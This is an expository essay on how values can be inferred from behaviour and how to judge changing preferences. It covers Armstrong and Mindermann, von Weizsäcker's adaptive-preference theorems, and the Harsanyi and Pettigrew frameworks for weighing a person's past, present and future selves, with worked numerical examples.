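Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that people choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If not smoking has value 0 and smoking has value *v*, the smoker smokes with probability *e*^*v*/(*e*^*v* + 1). If she smokes on 95 per cent of occasions, *e*^*v* is 19 and *v* is about 2.9, so the observer would conclude that she likes smoking a great deal. This assumption rules out the perverse smoker, but also the addicted one.

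To interpret a smoker as addicted rather than content, we could assume that what people say in calm moments reveals their values better than what they do while craving something. If she says over breakfast that she wishes she had never started, that would then be evidence of addiction. The assumption is plausible for smokers, but people whom a cult has successfully indoctrinated also endorse their new values calmly. Anyone who thinks indoctrination hides their true values needs a further premise about how they came to endorse the new ones.

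Another possibility is to look inside the person. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only four tens would beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the four tens. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

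Reading a program's code shows what it values only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and brain cells don't have even these labels. Suppose a scanner finds a signal that occurs before every cigarette a person smokes. The signal might be desire, expected pleasure or compulsion, and a researcher must decide what would make it one rather than another.

People rarely notice that they rely on such assumptions, because they share so many of them, such as the assumption that a neighbour doesn't want to be burned. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. They add that philosophical methods such as reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgements, have all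 been underdefined and disputed.

### Do true values exist?

Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of Hume's problem about "is" and "ought". The comparison is inexact, because "She hates smoking" is a claim about her psychology and is therefore descriptive on Russell's definition. The comparison would be closer if "what she really values" meant what is good for her, or what other people ought to help her get.

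The theorem is about what behaviour can reveal. Someone who learns only that two numbers add up to 10 cannot work out either of them, but both numbers still exist. Likewise, Alice had a definite aim in each version of her program, although her call did not reveal it.

Donald Davidson argued that we cannot interpret people as having beliefs and desires unless we take them to be largely rational. If he was right, the perverse smoker is impossible, because a person who always did the opposite of what she supposedly wanted would not count as wanting it. We could then reject the perverse explanation in favor of the contented one because of what "want" means, without any moral premise. But this would not help us choose between contentment and addiction, since both smokers are rational most of the time.

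The case of Joe gives a better reason than the theorem to doubt that people have precise true values. If how much he wants cake depends on where it is placed, even when he reasons perfectly, there may be no fact about exactly how much he wants it. It can still be true that he would rather eat cake than be burned.

Armstrong and Mindermann also model someone whose behaviour another party has taken over, for example by propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Their model contains a switch that changes only how the person acts. One explanation is that her values change with the switch and she pursues the new ones rationally. Another is that her values stay the same but she can no longer act on them. Both explanations fit everything she does, whether the switch is on or off. So an observer who knew everything the convert would do inside and outside the congregation still wouldn't know whether her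 values had changed.

Armstrong and Mindermann think that, under any reasonable starting assumption, the values someone displays after such a takeover are very unlikely to be her real ones. This is easy to accept about brain surgery, but assuming it about a woman whose questions the congregation patiently answered for two years would mean siding with her family from the start.

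## Can a theorem show that a series of changes in taste is progress?

Even if nobody can discover a person's true values, we can ask her about each change as it comes. Suppose a woman's tastes change many times, and at every step she prefers what she will get next over what she has. It seems natural to call the whole series progress, even if she ends up with things she would have refused at the start. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, tried to make this idea precise and prove when it holds.

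He was responding to the difficulty that changing preferences cause for the desire account of the good life, which most economists use to measure welfare. If the economy itself changes people's preferences, he wrote, it is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. But someone who knew how the rod changed might still be able to use it. Von Weizsäcker therefore looked for a law about how preferences change. He concluded that welfare economics can survive changing preferences if and only if they are adaptive, meaning roughly that they shift in favour of what people already have. (Philosophers use "adaptive preferences" for preferences shrunk to fit deprivation, which is a different idea.)

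Von Weizsäcker's first theorem on the subject, from 1971, covered only two goods. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker 2005) reports that many theorists doubted anyone could extend it to more, and that nobody in economic theory followed it up. The 2005 paper does extend it, but simply defines preferences as adaptive if a series of improvements can never lead back to its starting point. His 2013 paper uses a definition that compares only two things at a time, and tries to prove from it that improvements never lead back to the start. His recent open-access book keeps both main theorems from 2013.

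### Getting used to things

A basket is a list of how much of each good a person consumes. If she consumed the same basket *x* for long enough, her preferences would settle. Von Weizsäcker calls these settled preferences the preferences induced by *x*. In his "class room model", settling takes one period, so her preferences today are those induced by yesterday's basket. In his "real world model", her preferences shift gradually.

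Preferences are adaptive, in the 2013 sense, if, for any two baskets *x* and *y*, a person who prefers *y* to *x* when she has the preferences induced by *x* also prefers *y* to *x* when she has those induced by *y*. The same must hold for liking *y* at least as much as *x*. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after moving there and getting used to it. Fixed preferences also count as adaptive, since they never change.

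Von Weizsäcker thinks people's preferences really are like this. He mentions experiments like the one with the coffee mug, and recalls that the Prussian kings had to push their subjects into eating potatoes, which the subjects later preferred to other staple foods. People also get bored and want fish after several days of meat, but he replies that over longer periods they still tend to eat what they are used to.

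He also argues that the opposite kind of preferences, where someone values things less when he has them, would not last. Such a person might sell his piano for 500 euros, miss it, and buy a similar one for 700. Like the stamp collector, he loses money by going in a circle. Von Weizsäcker expects learning and natural selection to weed out such preferences, but this doesn't show that everyone's preferences are adaptive. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Christoph Vanberg objects that a related argument, from the predictability of human behaviour, overlooks theories on which preferences are neither adaptive nor the opposite.

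In the classroom model, an improvement sequence is a finite series of baskets in which the person prefers each basket to the previous one, judging by the preferences that the previous basket induced. In a simplified version of von Weizsäcker's two-good example, the student spends his free time on thrillers and concerts, and judges a month by the formula *r*/thrillers + 1/concerts, where a lower score is better. Here *r* is the number of thrillers he is used to reading per concert, so a shortage of thrillers bothers him more when he is used to more of them.

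| Basket | Score when used to 4 thrillers, 1 concert | Score when used to 3 thrillers, 2 concerts | Score when used to 2 thrillers, 5 concerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 thrillers, 1 concert | 2.00 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 3 thrillers, 2 concerts | 1.83 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 2 thrillers, 5 concerts | 2.20 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because each column represents different tastes. At first, the student would refuse the last basket, since 2.20 is worse than 2.00, but he would accept the middle one. Once he is used to the middle basket, he prefers the last one, and once he is used to the last one, he doesn't want to go back.

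If we ask the student only about the first and last baskets, he prefers whichever he is used to, and we have no way to choose between his two answers. Von Weizsäcker compares the baskets by asking which one the student can reach from the other through a series of improvements. The student can get from the first to the last this way, but not from the last to the first.

### Three towns and a circle

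This way of breaking the tie fails if improvements can go round in a circle. Adaptive preferences rule out circles of two steps. If a woman moves from Berlin to Paris because she prefers it, she still prefers it when she is used to it, so she won't count moving back as an improvement. But suppose that there are three towns, and that she ranks them as follows:

| Town she is used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
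|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Paris | Berlin | Rome |
| Paris | Rome | Paris | Berlin |
| Rome | Berlin | Rome | Paris |

Each row is a complete and transitive ranking. She prefers Paris to Berlin whether she is used to Berlin or Paris, Rome to Paris whether she is used to Paris or Rome, and Berlin to Rome whether she is used to Rome or Berlin. These are the only cases to check, because in each row she prefers only one town to the one she is used to. Her preferences therefore meet the 2013 definition. Yet she can move from Berlin to Paris, then to Rome, and then back to Berlin, endorsing every move both before and after making it.

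Von Weizsäcker gives this example, using the letters A, B and C, to show that his theorem needs more than adaptive preferences. Her preferences would not be adaptive under the 2005 definition, which excludes every circle.

Theorem 1 of the 2013 paper states that adaptive preferences rule out circular improvement sequences if three further conditions hold. The first is continuity, which means that if she prefers one basket to another, she still does after any small enough change in either basket or in her preferences. The second is non-satiation, which means that whatever her preferences, she prefers one basket to another if it has more of every good in the other. Neither condition fits towns well, because she can't have slightly more of a town. Von Weizsäcker notes in 2005 that he cannot simply extend his theorem to goods that come only in whole units.

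The remaining condition, regularity, limits how tastes can differ. On a graph with thrillers along the bottom and concerts up the side, an indifference curve joins all the baskets that someone with certain tastes likes equally. With two goods, regularity requires that indifference curves for two different tastes either coincide or meet at most once. Roughly, this means that a person with one of the tastes must favour thrillers more than a person with the other does, across the whole graph.

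Each basket induces its own tastes, and these determine the slope of the indifference curve at that basket. With two goods and slopes that change smoothly, we can join the slopes into a family of curves that never cross, like the contour lines of a hill. Adaptive preferences and regularity together guarantee that anything the student prefers to his present basket lies uphill of his present contour. Every improvement takes him higher, so he can't get back to the start.

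With three or more goods, the slopes may not join up in this way, so von Weizsäcker has to strengthen regularity. He assumes, roughly, that if *x*, *y*, *z* is an improvement sequence, then some mixture of *x* and *z* could replace *y* as the middle step. He reasons that people who resist change should not need a detour. In the proof, he repeatedly replaces whichever basket is furthest from the plane through the starting basket, the final basket and zero. These replacements produce sequences that approach one in that plane, where the result for two goods applies. In our example, no town is a mixture of Berlin and Rome, so nothing can replace Paris.

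Von Weizsäcker shows that, given his other conditions, adaptive preferences exclude circles if and only if the extra assumption holds, that is, if every improvement sequence has a counterpart in such a plane. So for three or more goods, adaptive preferences alone don't exclude circles, and someone who doubts that improvements are never circular has equal reason to doubt the extra assumption.

He also gives a much shorter proof, which works for any number of goods but compares satisfaction across different tastes. It assumes that people are never more satisfied with a basket than when they are used to it. Suppose that when the woman is used to Berlin, her satisfaction with Berlin is 2 and her satisfaction with Paris would be 3. Once she is used to Paris, it gives her at least 3, and Rome, which she now prefers, gives her more, say 4. Once she is used to Rome, it gives her at least 4, and Berlin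 gives her more, say 5. When she is used to Berlin again, it should give her at least 5, but we assumed that it gives her 2. The same contradiction arises whatever numbers we choose, so her rankings violate the assumption. But an economist who could compare satisfaction across tastes would have much less need of the theorem.

### A ranking that does not change

In Theorem 2, von Weizsäcker assumes that there are no circles, and that demand satisfies continuity, non-satiation and long-run stability. Long-run stability means that if prices and a person's income stay fixed, she ends up buying the same basket whatever her tastes were at the start. He proves that under these assumptions there is a function *V* that gives each basket a number, with *V*(*y*) greater than *V*(*x*) if and only if some improvement sequence leads from *x* to *y*.

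He calls *V* a quasi-utility function. Like an ordinary utility function, it ranks all baskets and does not depend on what the person consumed in the past, but it need not match the preferences she has at any particular time. In the student's case, we can calculate *V* by multiplying the number of thrillers by the number of concerts, which gives 4 for the first basket, 6 for the second and 10 for the third.

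The proof uses what people buy in the long run. Suppose a woman ends up buying *y* at prices at which she could have afforded *x*. Now suppose she starts at *x* and faces those prices with a budget slightly too small for *y*. If the budget is close enough to what *y* costs, she can immediately buy something she prefers to *x*. As her tastes adapt, her purchases settle near *y*, and a small rise in her budget then takes her to *y*, so an improvement sequence leads from *x* to *y*. If she ended up buying *y* when she could have afforded *x*, *z* when she could have afforded *y*, and *x* when she could have afforded *z*, these sequences would form a circle, which Theorem 2 assumes cannot happen. By a standard result in economics, purchases without such circles fit some utility function, and this function is *V*.

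Von Weizsäcker then derives that preferences must be adaptive if improvements cannot form a circle. If someone used to *x* prefers *y*, moving to *y* is an improvement. If she preferred *x* once she was used to *y*, moving back would also be an improvement, and the two moves would form a circle. Continuity rules out a tie, so she must still prefer *y*. This gives him his "if and only if", which holds only under the conditions of both theorems.

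Long-run demand may well depend on where a person starts. Von Weizsäcker suggests that the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of financing health care, and that two of the three countries could probably do better with another's system. None of them will switch, because the first steps look like losses by their present preferences. He says he can prove a similar theorem for such cases when there are only two goods, but he doesn't give the proof in the paper.

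Even when all the conditions hold, *V* ranks baskets, not tastes. If we swap thrillers and concerts in the table, a student who begins with one thriller and four concerts a month moves by equally welcome steps to five thrillers and two concerts. His *V* also rises from 4 to 10. Someone who thinks late Beethoven is better than thrillers will say that the original student improved and this one was corrupted, but by von Weizsäcker's measure they have made the same progress.

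### From welcome steps to progress

So far, the theorems imply only that a person can move from certain baskets to others by steps they welcome. To call this progress, von Weizsäcker adds the Improvement Axiom. It applies to people who start with the preferences their present basket induces and can either keep that basket for good or follow an improvement sequence. They know that their preferences will change along the sequence, though not exactly how. According to the axiom, they prefer the sequence, provided they expect that no improvement sequence will bring them back to where they began.

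Von Weizsäcker considers this a rather weak assumption, and the only place where he compares different preferences. Other economists, such as Gary Becker, had used meta-preferences to make such comparisons. Von Weizsäcker objects that if a person's meta-preferences never change, they are just fixed preferences under another name.

The axiom is plausible for the student, who wants more concerts now and expects to like them better later. Christoph Vanberg finds it much less plausible for alcohol and tobacco. Suppose a woman smokes only at parties, and cigarettes become slightly cheaper. She buys a few more, which makes her better off by her present preferences. As she gets used to smoking, she spends more and more of an unchanged income on it. In the continuous-time version of the theory, changes in what people buy within a fixed budget never count as a decline, because at every moment they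 prefer their present purchases to those they have just given up. If her income then rises a little, the whole series counts as an improvement sequence. Many people who foresaw these changes in themselves would rather keep their old habits.

Von Weizsäcker suggests that a regular smoker may be stuck at a basket with a lower *V* than one without cigarettes that she could also afford. She may lack the willpower to switch, or need help from others. He would consider cigarette advertising illegitimate if it kept her stuck. This answers the objection for smokers whose *V* is higher without cigarettes. But *V* depends on which sequences a person would accept, so for some smokers *V* may be higher with cigarettes.

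The axiom also does not imply that the last basket is better than the first, because it is about whole sequences. Someone can prefer a journey to staying at home without preferring the destination to home. Christoph Vanberg points out that von Weizsäcker needs a further axiom: if a person prefers a sequence, an economist may judge its last basket better than its first, even if the person would disagree at the start. The theorems do not prove this axiom, and it is the one that people who disagree about value change would dispute.

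The man who watches home repair videos shows why. Suppose that each video the recommender selects is slightly stranger than the last, that he prefers it to the last one, and that he never wants to go back. He is then on a non-circular improvement sequence. His family, who think he is getting worse with every step, wouldn't expect a circle either, since a steady decline doesn't return to its starting point. The absence of circles is therefore consistent with the later baskets being either better or worse.

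In 2005 von Weizsäcker extended the theory to groups of people who influence one another's tastes, adding the requirement that everybody be on an improvement path. A path then counts as progress even if one person gains very little while her neighbour gains a great deal. He acknowledges that people may be less willing to accept the Improvement Axiom here, since it now implies that they don't mind the neighbour's larger gain.

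### Respecting choices instead

If *V* shows what is truly better for someone, an official might use it to overrule them. At the beginning, the student would refuse to trade his four thrillers and one concert for two thrillers and five concerts. But *V* ranks the second basket higher, so the official might impose it at once and skip the steps that the student would have accepted. Christoph Vanberg thinks this reading of the theory could justify coercion, as when parents force a child to play the piano.

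Von Weizsäcker would probably not welcome this. In the 2013 paper, he compares a free choice to a secret ballot, which counts regardless of the voter's reasons. He also expects progress to come mainly from entrepreneurs such as Steve Jobs, who introduce products that most people would have voted against but later come to like. Nobody has to buy these products. But if what matters is that people choose for themselves, as Christoph Vanberg replies, then no single correct ranking is needed, and it doesn't matter whether preferences are adaptive.

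Viktor Vanberg, another economist, had already worked out such an approach. He distinguishes utility individualism, which judges policies by how well they serve people's interests, from choice individualism, which judges them by whether people voluntarily agree to them. A choice individualist can allow for changing preferences, because people always choose with the preferences they have at the time. Advisers may warn the student that university will probably change his tastes, but they may not decide for him. If this is a workable basis for economics, von Weizsäcker's "only if" claim is false.

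Viktor Vanberg requires choices to be voluntary and informed, but being informed may not be enough. In a 2013 study by Scott Halpern and colleagues, seriously ill patients filled in a form about their future care. When comfort care was already ticked, 77 per cent chose it, compared with 66 per cent when nothing was ticked and 43 per cent when life-extending treatment was ticked. The researchers then explained this to the patients and let them change their answers, but only two out of 132 did.

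The patients may have come to prefer what they had chosen, as von Weizsäcker would predict, or they may have had no firm preference to begin with. Either way, almost all of them endorsed their choices after learning how the form had influenced them, although many would presumably have chosen differently on another form. Answers that depend so much on a ticked box don't seem to show which form was better for the patients, though a choice individualist could say that each answer was informed and should stand.

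In a 2014 article, von Weizsäcker proposed a condition on how people acquire preferences. He granted that others influence almost everything we want, and considered this acceptable as long as no influence has a monopoly. By this standard, the convert's new values are suspect if the congregation cut her off from her friends, but not if it answered her questions while she went on seeing them. His condition doesn't use *V* or improvement sequences. It may be too weak, since someone surrounded by competing preachers, advertisers and friends can still pick up her preferences without examining them. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes a person's opportunities from her control over the process of choosing, and competition mainly adds opportunities.

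### Preferences shrunk by deprivation

The philosophers' sense of "adaptive preferences" comes from Jon Elster, who in 1982 illustrated it with the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and oppression. Nussbaum described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for decades, earned less than the men for heavier work, and did not complain or think this unjust. If we measured her welfare by whether she got what she had learned to want, we would underestimate how badly off she was.

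Von Weizsäcker acknowledged in 2005 that Elster's sense and his own are closely related, since a person who discounts what she cannot get also favours what she has. This looks damaging for his theory, because it suggests that the theory treats deprived people's contentment as evidence that they are well off.

His theory does better here than asking people what they prefer. The original table can also describe a choice between household comforts, in place of thrillers, and schooling, in place of concerts. A girl who is used to 2 units of comforts and 5 of schooling has to leave school, and ends up with 4 of comforts and 1 of schooling. Once she is used to this, she prefers it to her old life, by 2.00 to 2.20, but *V* has fallen from 10 to 4. Leaving school was not an improvement by the preferences she had at the time, whereas a series of steps that she would welcome leads from her present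 life back to the old one. The theory therefore implies that she has lost something, even though she would deny it.

This reply depends on how much schooling affects *V*. In the example, 11 units of comforts and 1 of schooling have a *V* of 11, so enough comforts would more than make up for the schooling the girl lost. Nussbaum would reject this, because she holds that a larger amount of one central good cannot satisfy the need for another. The rate at which the girl trades schooling for comforts also depends on how her tastes adapt, and she may have learned to adapt that way from the people who took her out of school.

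## Can one formula weigh a person's past, present and future values?

Von Weizsäcker judged each change by the tastes a person had just before it. We could instead treat her past, present and future selves as members of a committee and combine their verdicts into one ranking.

It is not obvious that a person's past values should count. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a man who for years wanted above all to be a poet and has now lost all interest. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants this only if she will still feel like swimming then. But the man wanted to be a poet whether or not he would go on wanting it. Even so, few people think he now has a reason to write poems. Parfit used the case against the view that we should fulfil the desires we have over our whole lives, no matter when we have them. That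 view implies that the man should write poetry if his old desire was strong and lasted long enough.

Future desires raise another problem, because they can depend on what we choose. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries, and being married if she stays single. Suppose her attitudes would be as follows:

| | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being single |
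|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 4 | 6 |
| If she stays single | 7 | 5 |

Whether she marries or stays single, she will wish she had done the other. Bykvist argues that how she would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant to what is prudent, which excludes the ratings of 6 and 7. If we then compare the 4 she would give marriage if married with the 5 she would give single life if single, she should stay single.

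### Choices we cannot value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often cannot fill in such a table. She calls an experience transformative if it changes someone's core preferences and teaches her what a kind of life is like, which she could not have learned any other way. Her main example is having a first child.

As Strohmaier and Messerli reconstruct Paul's argument, people usually evaluate a possible future by imagining it from the inside. Someone without children cannot imagine parenthood well enough to do this, so they cannot assign it a utility. Without one, they cannot calculate the expected utility of having a child, and so cannot rationally rank it against remaining childless. Paul thinks that statistics about other parents are too coarse to help, and that a choice based on them would not be authentic. She proposes that people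 instead ask how much they want to discover what the new life is like. Strohmaier and Messerli object that a choice made this way would also be inauthentic by Paul's standard, because it does not involve imagining the outcome.

Other philosophers think testimony is good enough. Suppose 40 per cent of parents who used to be like this woman give parenthood a utility of 2, and the other 60 per cent give it 4. Richard Pettigrew argues that she can use the expected value, 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Yoaav Isaacs objects that utilities in the standard sense cannot be compared between people, so we cannot average them without further information.

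Kevin Reuter and Messerli showed that she may not need the missing number. Suppose her partner's wishes account for 40 per cent of her decision, money for 35 per cent and the experience of parenthood for 25 per cent. Her partner wants a child, and money counts equally for both options. Even if the experience would be as bad as possible, having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575, while not having one scores 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. Paul and two colleagues replied that people may give the experience little weight only because they find it hard to evaluate.

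Marvin Mathony and Messerli also compared how well people predict their happiness after transformative and ordinary experiences, and found they did about equally badly at both. This suggests that parenthood is uncertain in much the same way as many other things, though Paul was concerned with more than happiness. If the woman prefers travelling now but would later prefer family life, she still has to decide which preference to act on, even if she can predict the change perfectly.

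### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 was about combining the preferences of different people. It assumes that each person ranks gambles by their expected utility and that the overall ranking does the same. It also assumes that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the overall ranking ranks them equally, and if everyone prefers one, it ranks that one higher. Harsanyi proved that the overall utility of an outcome is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. He avoided Arrow's impossibility by considering one set of preferences instead of asking for a rule that works for all possible ones.

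We can see how the proof works by replacing the people with a present self and a future self. Let each have utility 1 if her life satisfies her and 0 if it does not. In the first gamble, a coin toss decides which of the two is satisfied. In the second, heads satisfies both and tails satisfies neither. Each self has an even chance of satisfaction in both gambles, so each is indifferent between them, and by unanimity the overall ranking must be indifferent too. Since it also follows expected utility, we can write *V* for overall utility and conclude:

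½*V*(present only) + ½*V*(future only) = ½*V*(both) + ½*V*(neither)

If we set *V*(neither) to 0, the value of satisfying both selves is the sum of the values of satisfying each alone. The full proof extends this reasoning to all levels of utility.

Harsanyi's conditions are more demanding than they look. Some people would prefer the first gamble because it rules out a life that satisfies neither self, while others would prefer the second because it rules out a life that satisfies only one. Both preferences are understandable, but anyone who has either must reject one of the conditions.

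The theorem also leaves the weights open. Suppose a woman who used to long to be a poet is choosing between poetry and the civil service. Her selves rate the two lives as follows:

| | Poet | Civil servant |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 10 | 2 |
| Present self | 6 | 5 |
| Future self | 2 | 8 |

If all three selves get equal weight, the poet's life wins by 6 to 5. If the past self gets no weight and the other two get half each, the civil servant's life wins by 6.5 to 4. Both sets of weights are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi appealed to impartiality to argue for weighting different people equally, but Parfit's case casts doubt on whether someone should be impartial between her present values and those she dropped ten years ago.

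### Do the utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. The utilities in the theorem come from people's preferences among gambles, and the proof does not show that they measure how well off anyone is.

Suppose we could measure welfare directly, and each self is cautious, so her utility is the square root of her welfare. She would accept a certain welfare of 25 in place of an even chance of 100 or 0, since both have an expected utility of 5. Now compare a life that gives the present self 100 and the future self 0 with a life that gives each of them 36. The first life contains more welfare (100 against 72), but the second has more total utility (12 against 10), so Harsanyi's formula with equal weights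 favours the second. The quantity that Harsanyi proved we should add up may therefore not be welfare.

Harsanyi answered that the risks people take show how much things matter to them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, quotes Harsanyi's example of a person who risks his life escaping from a despotic government so that he can attend university. The example shows that risk-taking is evidence of strong desire, but it doesn't show that twice the utility is twice the welfare.

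Hilary Greaves gave a more ambitious reply in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (2017). She argues that words like "well-being" have never been precise enough to pick out one numerical quantity. If so, we cannot ask whether Harsanyi's utilities match the true amounts of welfare, and using his utilities is a legitimate way of making the word precise. Her argument is persuasive if we can tell how much better one life is than another only by weighing them against each other. A hedonist who thinks pleasure comes in definite amounts can reject it.

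Pettigrew takes a position between these. He thinks desires have real strengths, which show up in how disappointed we are, how much we hope and what we choose. Our preferences among gambles measure these strengths roughly as a thermometer measures temperature, and can sometimes give a wrong reading. On this view, the numbers in the poet's table represent strengths of desire rather than the preferences themselves, so we can treat them as measures of welfare only if some desire theory of well-being is correct.

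### Pettigrew's route to the same formula

Pettigrew spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he cared about. He proposes that someone in this position should think of herself as a group of her past, present and possible future selves, and maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Harsanyi arrived at the same kind of formula, but Pettigrew does not use Harsanyi's theorem and rejects its unanimity condition.

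One of his examples shows why. Maura and Noni could see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Both rate staying at home at 0. Maura would rate a film about the president at 3 and a modern political drama at −5, and is 75 per cent sure that the film is about the president. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75 per cent sure that it is a drama. Each expects a utility of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1, so both want to go. Yet whichever film it is, one of them will rate it at 3 and the other at −5, an average of −1, which is worse than staying at home. They agree about going only because they have both opposite tastes and opposite beliefs about the film. Pettigrew thinks that we should combine people's reasons, meaning their beliefs and utilities, rather than the preferences that result from them.

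For a single person, Pettigrew uses only her present beliefs. All her selves want their beliefs to be true, and her present beliefs should already reflect whatever she knows about the others' beliefs. Her selves have no such common aim in what they value, so he averages their utilities. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, so it doesn't cover Maura and Noni. Pettigrew cites a 1995 theorem of Mongin's, which shows that when people differ in both beliefs and values, there is often no overall ranking that respects unanimity and also follows expected utility.

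The cinema example also raises a problem for Pettigrew. If we describe the option as "seeing *Washington*", each woman gives it a utility of 1, so the average is 1 and they should go. If we distinguish the two kinds of film, the average is −1 and they should stay at home. Matthias Hild showed in 2001 that the recommendation can switch back and forth without end as the descriptions become more detailed. Pettigrew shows that his own formula has the same fault. In his example, adopting a girl called Sophie beats not adopting her by 2 to 1, but loses by 0 to 1 once we distinguish the futures in which she is introverted from those in which she is extroverted. He proposes describing each outcome in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about. That is reasonable, but someone whose values are about to change may not know what she will come to care about.

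Pettigrew's argument for averaging starts from the idea that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. Suppose the woman in our example settled on overall scores of 3 for the poet's life and 1 for the civil servant's. If we plot each self's pair of scores as a point on a graph, the straight-line distance from (3, 1) is about 7.1 to the past self, 5 to the present self and 7.1 to the future self. The equal average, (6, 5), is closer to all three, at distances of 5, 0 and 5. Pettigrew uses a general theorem that a compromise can be replaced by one closer to every self if and only if it is not a weighted average of their scores.

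The result depends on how we measure distance. We could instead add up the differences between the scores, like counting blocks walked in a city. With only the present self, at (6, 5), and the future self, at (2, 8), the compromise (6, 8) is 3 blocks from the first and 4 from the second. The two selves are 7 blocks apart, so any compromise closer to one self than (6, 8) is must be further from the other. So (6, 8) passes the test, although it isn't a weighted average.

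Pettigrew rules out this measure with five conditions on distance, the last of which is crucial. It applies when two of a person's scores trade places, so that she now ranks those options in the opposite order to someone she used to agree with. The swap must always take her further from that person, and two such swaps must add the same distance if the gaps between the scores are the same. The first requirement is natural, but the second is much less so, and someone who had no view about it before seeing the proof has little reason to adopt it.

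### How much should each self count?

If a person gives all the weight to her present self, she can never act on values she does not yet have, unless doing so happens to serve her present ones. Giving it all to her future self means she should adopt whatever values she will find easiest to satisfy. Pettigrew considers both results unacceptable, but he thinks rationality puts few strict limits on the weights in between.

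Pettigrew does offer reasons for choosing some weights over others, which Strohmaier and Messerli summarise. A past self may deserve some weight if the present self benefits from her sacrifices. If our would-be poet spent her twenties in a cold room learning to write, she may owe her younger self something. A future self should count for less if she will share few of the present self's memories and beliefs, an idea Pettigrew takes from Parfit. She should also count for less if her values are very different. A student who despises people who care about money would feel alienated from himself if he studied business because he expected to become one of them.

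Isaacs thinks no weights are needed, because an agent should maximise expected utility by her current beliefs and utilities, even if this frustrates a later self who wants the opposite. One can add that most people already care what their future selves will want, so giving those selves separate weight would count them twice. Strohmaier and Messerli reply with the case of Luke, who loves his work and expects that he will one day prefer to retire and go fishing. He might resent this prospect so much that he saves less money to prevent it, in which case his present preferences would take account of his future ones only by working against them.

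Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposes following one's meta-preferences, which also avoids weights. A woman deciding whether to have a child would ask whether she wants to become someone who prefers family life to travel. But motherhood may also change her answer, and then she would have to decide whether to follow her present or her future meta-preferences.

Strohmaier and Messerli find Pettigrew's theory more promising than either alternative, but they have two main worries about it. The first is that people may not know what their past utilities were. Mothers remember that childbirth was painful but often cannot recall how the pain felt, and memories of how much we valued an experience are unreliable too. Averaging over several possible pasts, as Pettigrew does with possible futures, would not fit his reason for counting past selves. He counts them because we owe them something for the sacrifices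 they made, and a sacrifice that someone only might have made creates no such debt.

Strohmaier and Messerli also worry about the weights. Pettigrew narrows them down by appealing to what is reasonable, including near-moral considerations such as whether someone has "sold out". Strohmaier and Messerli ask whether a person who denies that there are moral facts could then ever choose rationally when her values might change. Pettigrew could reply that his theory is useful even without precise weights. For example, the would-be poet can ignore her past self and ask how much weight her present self would need for poetry to win. Her present self favours poetry by 1 point and her future self favours the civil service by 6, so her present self would need more than six-sevenths of the weight. If she thinks that no reasonable person would favour the present that heavily, the civil service is the clear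 choice. But if she also gives her past self a quarter of the weight, poetry wins whenever her present self has more than about 36 per cent. Her choice then depends more on whether she owes anything to her younger self than on the mathematics.

### Selves who exist only if we choose them

The poet's table has a single future self who rates both lives. But the woman would probably come to value poetry more if she became a poet. Suppose the future self in the table is who she would be as a civil servant, and that as a poet she would rate the poet's life at 9. With the same weights as before, half on the present and half on the future, poetry now scores (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5 and the civil service still scores 6.5, so the verdict changes to poetry.

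Harsanyi's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a fixed set of individuals who each rank all the options. Population ethics has the same difficulty with choices that affect who will be born. Pettigrew evaluates each possible life using only the attitudes that the selves in it have to that life. If every possible self were asked about both lives, the future poet would have a say in a life where she never exists. His approach fits Bykvist's point that attitudes to lives one never leads are irrelevant.

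Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and rate police work at 10 and conservation at 1. If she goes into conservation, her values will not change. If we ignore her past and give her present self weight α and her future self weight 1 − α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7. The calculation does not use the rating of 1 that she would give conservation as a police officer.

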